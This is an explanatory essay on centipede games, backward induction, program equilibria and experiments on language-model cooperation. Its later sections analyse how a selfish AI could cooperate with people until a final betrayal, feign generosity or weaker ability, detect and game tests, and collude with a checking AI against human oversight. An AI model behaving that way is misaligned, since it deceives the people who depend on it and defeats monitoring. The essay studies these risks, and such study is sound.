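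In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) looked for backward induction in a game about a shared pot. In each of ten rounds, four players decide how many of their 20 tokens to contribute. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 of a token to each player, so a player loses 0.6 of a token for each one contributed, while the other three gain 1.2 between them. Human contributions in an earlier experiment fell by about 0.9 tokens per round, whereas the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size.

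The largest model contributed about 2 to 3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it did. But when Teo told it that it was in the last round, it kept contributing its usual amount in all but one of the settings tested. Teo concludes that the model had learned to associate fixed-length games with less cooperation but did not work out what this implied for each round.

Teo tested only Qwen 2.5, an older family of models from Alibaba, with at most 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). As Teo notes, some of Affonso's models betrayed in the last round, so larger models may behave differently.

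Sustained cooperation can't show whether players use backward induction if they don't know when the game will end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models cooperated about 90 percent of the time through the last round of a 15-round prisoner's dilemma. The first version of the paper compared this with the backward-induction solution, but a correction withdrew the comparison because the prompts had not told the models how long the game would last. The same limit applies to *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), which follows a model's written reasoning through 30 rounds without telling the model when the game will end.

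### Does reasoning first make models less cooperative?

Affonso compared three pairs of models in which one member reasons before answering and the other does not.

| Pair | Cooperation without reasoning | Cooperation with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 31.0% | 36.6% |

Reasoning raised the score for strategic depth, which includes the centipede games, in all three pairs without generally reducing cooperation. Cooperation barely changed in the first two pairs. In the third, the reasoning model, R1, cooperated more than V3, but they are separate models and may differ in other ways.

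Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) found in *SODE* that reasoning can damage cooperation without backward induction. They tested three small reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think) in repeated prisoner's dilemmas with the same payoffs as Affonso's standard game. They also tested two models without this kind of reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

In its written reasoning, Qwen3-8B often calculated the payoff of a single round. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 3p on average and betraying yields 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1. Betraying always yields more, so the model betrayed. This calculation is correct for one round but ignores how the opponent will respond in the next. A player who reasons this way doesn't consider when the game ends, and so will betray as readily in round 1 as in round 10.

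The researchers then added a reminder that the choice with the highest payoff in one round may not give the highest total. Qwen3-8B became better at cooperating with partners who cooperated in return. The gap between its cooperation rates with generous and exploitative partners grew from 53 to 80 percentage points, and its first betrayal in ten-round games came later. If the model had been betraying because of backward induction, a reminder about the total should not have made it cooperate more.

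Jung and colleagues also grouped five copies of the same model and had every pair play ten rounds. In some groups, they instructed two of the five to keep cooperating, much like the resilient cooperators in Mao and colleagues' experiment with people. This made the other three cooperate more in groups of reasoning models, but not in groups of models without reasoning. Cooperation did not unravel as neatly as it does among people, because some models betrayed at scattered points or switched back and forth between cooperating and betraying.

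Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters are far less capable than the leading ones. The experiments by Affonso and by Saponara and colleagues include stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, but these are still at least a generation behind the strongest public models of December 2026. Play has changed a lot between versions, so the newest models could behave quite differently.

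## What follows for highly capable AI agents?

Some people who worry about advanced AI expect superintelligent systems to cooperate with each other and exclude humans. The centipede game seems to imply the opposite, since players who reason perfectly, and know this about each other, stop at node 1. But AI agents that could read each other's programs might not meet all the premises of that argument. Against people, even a completely selfish AI would usually have reason to pass for most of the game.

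### The claim about superintelligences

*AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, considers a world containing humanity and 20 superintelligences with different goals. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the natural outcome is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity."

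His reason is that superintelligences could reason about each other's code, which people can't do reliably. He concludes that people can't stay safe by having one AI check another's work. The AI being checked could commit to sharing its gains with any checker that approved its work, and a checker able to verify that commitment would have a reason to approve.

Suppose two of these superintelligences play the chess studies' game, each caring only about its own money. Each can work back from node 6 and knows that the other can too, so neither can hope, as a student might, that its opponent won't see the solution. The game therefore ends at node 1 with payoffs of $4 and $1, far less than most of the American chess players earned. On this argument, players stop earlier when they reason better and when they know more surely that their opponents do too.

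### What unravelling requires

The argument for stopping at node 1 relies on five premises:

- Both players know of a last step that the game can't go beyond.
- They can't bind themselves to pass.
- Each cares only about its own payoff.
- Their rationality is common knowledge.
- Each treats the other's choices as independent of its own.

Interactions between AI agents may have no agreed end. Yudkowsky's blog post *The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a 100-round game between humanity and an AI that values only paperclips. One commenter pointed out that cooperation can pay if the players don't know how many rounds there will be. Cooperation can also pay in a centipede game with no last node. Suppose the game may end at random after each pass, with the pot divided as if the next player had stopped. If the opponent always passes, a player gains by passing as long as the chance of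 the game ending after each pass is below six in seven. Stopping at once is also an equilibrium, so an open end allows cooperation but doesn't guarantee it.

An uncertain end doesn't prevent unravelling if both players know a limit on the game's length. If the game might break off at any time but can't go past node 1,000, backward induction can start there and still leads to a stop at node 1. Highly capable agents may be better than people at working out such limits, for instance from the finite supply of whatever they are dividing, which would make unravelling more likely.

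Yudkowsky's superintelligences count as selfish here because they have different goals. Two copies of an AI working toward the same goal would not be selfish in this sense, so they would treat the pot as shared and pass to the end, where it is worth $320. Intelligence alone doesn't determine whether agents are selfish in this way. Affonso tested 25 language models and found that the company behind a model explained more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size or reasoning ability did.

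Aumann's theorem requires common knowledge of rationality, and very small doubts can undo its conclusion. In the model with generous players, selfish first players pass at node 1 if at least one player in 343 is generous. Each further pair of nodes divides that share by seven, so in a 12-node game one generous player in about 118,000 would be enough, a chance so small that people can hardly rule it out.

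AI agents might be able to establish common knowledge of rationality. As *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) points out, source code determines how an AI behaves, so others can sometimes predict its behaviour by inspecting the code or running a copy. But an agent that can check whether another is rational can probably also check whether the other has committed to passing. The transparency that would support common knowledge of rationality would therefore undermine the premise that commitments are impossible. Agents without that transparency would still have doubts about each other, as people do.

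### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, analyzed games in which players submit computer programs that can read each other's text before acting. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, if both players submit a program that cooperates with an identical program and betrays any other, both cooperate. A player who submitted anything else would face betrayal, so neither gains by changing programs.

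The three-node game used earlier to explain Aumann's proof shows how this would change a centipede game. The last column shows which endings programs could sustain.

| Game ends at | First player gets | Second player gets | Can programs sustain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | $4 | $1 | Yes |
| Node 2 | $2 | $8 | No |
| Node 3 | $16 | $4 | Yes |
| Nobody stops | $8 | $32 | Yes |

Suppose both players submit this program: "If the other program has the same text as this one, pass at every node. Otherwise, stop at the first opportunity." The programs compare texts, find a match and pass throughout, so one player receives $8 and the other $32.

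The first player would rather stop at node 3 and take $16. But a program that did so would have a different text, and the second player's program would respond by stopping at node 2. The first player could then get at most $4, by stopping at node 1. The second player already gets their highest possible payoff, so neither player has a reason to switch.

Programs can sustain an ending at node 3 in the same way. The second player would prefer to take $8 at node 2, but if they submitted a program that did so, the first player's program would detect the different text and stop at node 1, leaving the second player with $1.

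Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any possible outcome in which each player gets at least as much as they could get if the other player tried to minimize their payoff. Here those minimums are $4 for the first player and $1 for the second, which rule out only the ending at node 2. The same is true of the six-node game, so programs could sustain stopping at node 1 as well as continuing to the final payoffs of $256 and $64.

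### Why readable programs may not be enough

The players may disagree about which ending to sustain. In the three-node game, the first player does best if the game ends at node 3, and the second does best if nobody stops. If each submits a program that accepts only that player's preferred ending, the programs' texts differ, both programs punish, and the game ends at node 1. Two perfectly transparent agents would then get the same $4 and $1 as two agents who couldn't commit. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) notes that earlier research focused on the equilibria of such games and neglected cases where players fail to settle on the same equilibrium. Greater intelligence might help agents find a compromise, but each would still gain by being the one that refuses to give way.

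Requiring identical text is also fragile. Two such programs will betray each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) observes. The paper describes programs that can instead look for a proof that the other program will cooperate, even with limited computing power.

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does against it, much like tit-for-tat. When two of these programs meet, each may simulate the other simulating it, but eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates outright and the rest copy it. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), this works even against programs that are hard to interpret, which would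 matter for AI systems built from neural networks.

The method gets harder with more players, because each simulation can start two more in a three-player game and 19 more in a 20-player game. With 20 players, the simulations would multiply without end unless each program skipped them about 95 percent of the time, so Yudkowsky's 20 superintelligences would need some other way to coordinate.

A commitment also has to last, because once the second player has passed at node 2, the first player would gain $8 by swapping in a program that stops at node 3. The agents must therefore run the programs they committed to, and nobody must be able to replace those programs during the game. Companies that own rival AI systems would also have reasons to keep the programs secret. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reports early evidence that language-model agents have both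 cooperated and deceived in games where they can read programs.

### Copies in different roles

Two copies of the same AI might cooperate without any commitment by rejecting the premise that their choices are independent. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, each could reason that its copy will choose as it does, so either both will cooperate or both will betray, and mutual cooperation is better for each of them. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

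The argument that a copy will choose as you do is harder to apply in the centipede game because the players have different roles. Only the second player chooses between $128 and $64 at node 6. The first player can infer only that the copy will do what the first player would do in its place, and a selfish AI knows that it would take the $128. Facing a copy may just make the first player more certain that the other will stop. A commenter on *The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* raised a similar objection, that the choices of humanity and an AI that values paperclips are not at all symmetrical. Another replied that the two might still reason in the same way about different goals.

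The copies could restore the symmetry by choosing a plan for both roles before learning which one they have. If each role is equally likely, never stopping pays an average of $160, compared with $80 for stopping only at node 6. But a copy that reaches node 6 can still gain $64 by breaking the plan and stopping there.

In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2014) developed a version of this reasoning for players in different roles. They start from Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a clear one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it foresaw that you would take only that one, and nothing otherwise. Some people take both boxes because the contents can no longer change, while others take only the opaque box because the predictor would have foreseen whatever they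 chose. Fourny and colleagues consider both kinds of reasoning rational, and they apply the second to games between players who can predict each other perfectly.

Their method rules out any ending that a player who foresaw it would have prevented by stopping earlier. In the chess studies' game, a first player who foresaw a stop at node 2 would have stopped at node 1, taking $4 instead of $2. The game therefore can't end at node 2, and both players pass because every later ending gives the first player more than $4. Likewise, the game can't end at node 4, because the first player would have taken $16 at node 3, and it can't end at node 6, because the first player would have taken $64 at node 5. The only ending left is the one in which nobody stops.

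The difficulty is at node 6, where the second player is supposed to give up $64 because a first player who foresaw a stop there would have ended the game at node 5. But the second player already knows that the first player passed at node 5. This is like a version of Newcomb's problem in which the opaque box is open and you can see the $1 million inside. Even someone who would leave the $1,000 behind in the original problem might take it in this version.

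The reasoning is more convincing as advice about what kind of agent to become before the game starts. Suppose the first player at node 5 tries to predict what the second will do at node 6, and passes only if they expect a pass. If the prediction is right with probability p, then from node 5 on, a second player who would pass at node 6 averages 64p + 16(1 − p) dollars, and one who would stop averages 16p + 128(1 − p). The player who would pass earns more on average if p is above 70 percent. A developer who expected an AI to face opponents who could predict it that well might therefore build it to pass.

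*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) extends this approach to games in which players choose at the same time, but *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) notes that some of those games have no such solution.

Yudkowsky wrote in the comments on his post that he would cooperate with the paperclip AI if he thought it would take only the opaque box in a Newcomb's problem where he was the predictor. That requires a person who can predict the AI well. In *AGI Ruin* he argues that people can't predict a superintelligence well enough, so he expects them to be left out of such cooperation.

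### An AI playing against a person

A selfish AI that is good at predicting people has a simpler reason to pass. The table shows what it would have earned on average as the second player against the American chess players, given how often they stopped.

| AI's plan as second player | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| Stop at node 2 | $7.73 |
| Stop at node 4 | $25.59 |
| Stop at node 6 | $49.04 |
| Never stop | $28.55 |

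Against these opponents, the best plan for a selfish AI moving second is to pass at nodes 2 and 4, then take $128 at node 6. A generous AI would also pass at both nodes, so its opponent couldn't tell it from a selfish one until the last move. If the AI moved first, its opponent couldn't tell even then, because never stopping was the best plan for a selfish first player.

The better an AI predicts people, the closer to the end it can safely wait before betraying them, so a long record of cooperation is weak evidence that it will keep cooperating. The record would be more informative if it included occasions when the AI knew it could gain by betraying someone and cooperated anyway.

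An AI's written reasoning may not reveal much more. Affonso tested Gemini 3 models in ten-round games, and through round 9 their written reasoning often referred to trust and reputation. In round 10, when these models betrayed their partners, it shifted to words such as "strategic" and "defect."

People may also stop early against the AI if they think it reasons perfectly, as the students in the Spanish laboratory did against chess players. Someone confident enough that the AI will stop at node 2 will take the $4 at node 1. The AI would then get $1, even if it had planned to pass until node 6.

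Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed that the harm in such cases comes from being known to be rational, not from rationality itself. A selfish AI would therefore gain by seeming generous or less capable than it is, which is another reason not to read much into its early passes. A person's distrust of the AI can also be self-fulfilling. If the AI moves first and predicts that a suspicious person will stop at node 2, it will stop at node 1, as that person would have expected.

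People might do better if they could test the AI first. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes a trust game much like a two-node centipede game. Alice has $100,000 and can let a company's AI manage it. If the AI cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it betrays her, the company takes the whole $150,000. Alice expects betrayal, so she keeps her money.

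Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to run a copy of the AI and see what it will do. In one equilibrium she does this five times out of six, and the AI betrays her 7 percent of the time. On average she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. Cheaper tests would make the AI more reliable without making Alice test more often. If a test cost $1,000, for example, the AI would betray her 1 percent of the time. But there is still an equilibrium in which she expects betrayal and walks away without testing.

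Alice doesn't need to understand the AI's code, only to run it, so Yudkowsky's reason for leaving humans out may not apply to her. But Kovařík and colleagues assume that the AI either can't tell when it is in a test or can't act on that knowledge. A superintelligence might be able to do both, and MIRI warns in its list that a capable enough AI can choose its visible behavior to deceive.

### Can an AI be superhuman at the centipede game?

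In *Political economy of superhuman AI*, Ismail (2022) argued that people could keep any AI from being superhuman in all games. To be superhuman, an AI must earn more than a person in at least one game and less in none, and experts must never judge its strategy to be below average. The players swap roles so that neither benefits from moving first. Ismail assumed that people can read the AI's strategy and will choose their best reply to it, and that the AI can't predict what they will do.

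The proof uses a long centipede game. An AI that nearly always stopped at node 1 would be playing below average, because people who pass for a while earn much more. It must therefore pass fairly often, but then a person who can read its plan can stop just before it does. Suppose that in the game used in the chess studies, the AI plans to stop at node 5 when it moves first and node 6 when it moves second. The person stops at node 4 in the first case and node 5 in the second, earning $32 + $64 = $96, while the AI earns $8 + $16 = $24.

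Ismail assumes that the player who gives the best reply will also earn more, as long as the AI doesn't stop too often at node 1. With the chess studies' payoffs this is false, because the AI can choose at random. Suppose the AI passes until its last node and stops there with 85 percent probability. The person knows that probability but can't predict the outcome of the draw. Since 85 percent is just below the probability at which stopping and passing would earn the person the same on average, the person's best reply is to pass, even though the AI then earns more on average.

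| Roles | Person's average | AI's average |
|---|---|---|
| AI moves first | $32.80 | $59.20 |
| AI moves second | $65.60 | $118.40 |

The AI earns more in both roles, against an opponent who has read its strategy and replies perfectly. This doesn't refute the theorem, since the proof uses a game with different payoffs, but the proof doesn't show that such a strategy would fail there. Kovařík and colleagues also found a game in which the ability to simulate a player benefits only the simulated player.

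The definition of "superhuman" is also a problem, because earning less than the other player is a poor measure of failure in a game where both can gain. In the first example, the AI earned a quarter as much as the person, but its $24 was nearly five times the $5 each would have earned over the two games if the first mover had stopped immediately in both. Ismail nevertheless argues in the published version, *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence* (2024), that an AI should count as "general" only if it is superhuman in games of this kind too.

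Ismail accepts that a superhuman AI may be possible if any of the three assumptions fails. He recommends open access to AI research and strict regulation of digital copies of human brains. But the assumption about prediction rules out even rough, statistical forecasts, which don't require a copy of anyone's brain. The proof relies on experiments showing that most people pass early in long centipede games, and an AI could learn that from the same experiments.
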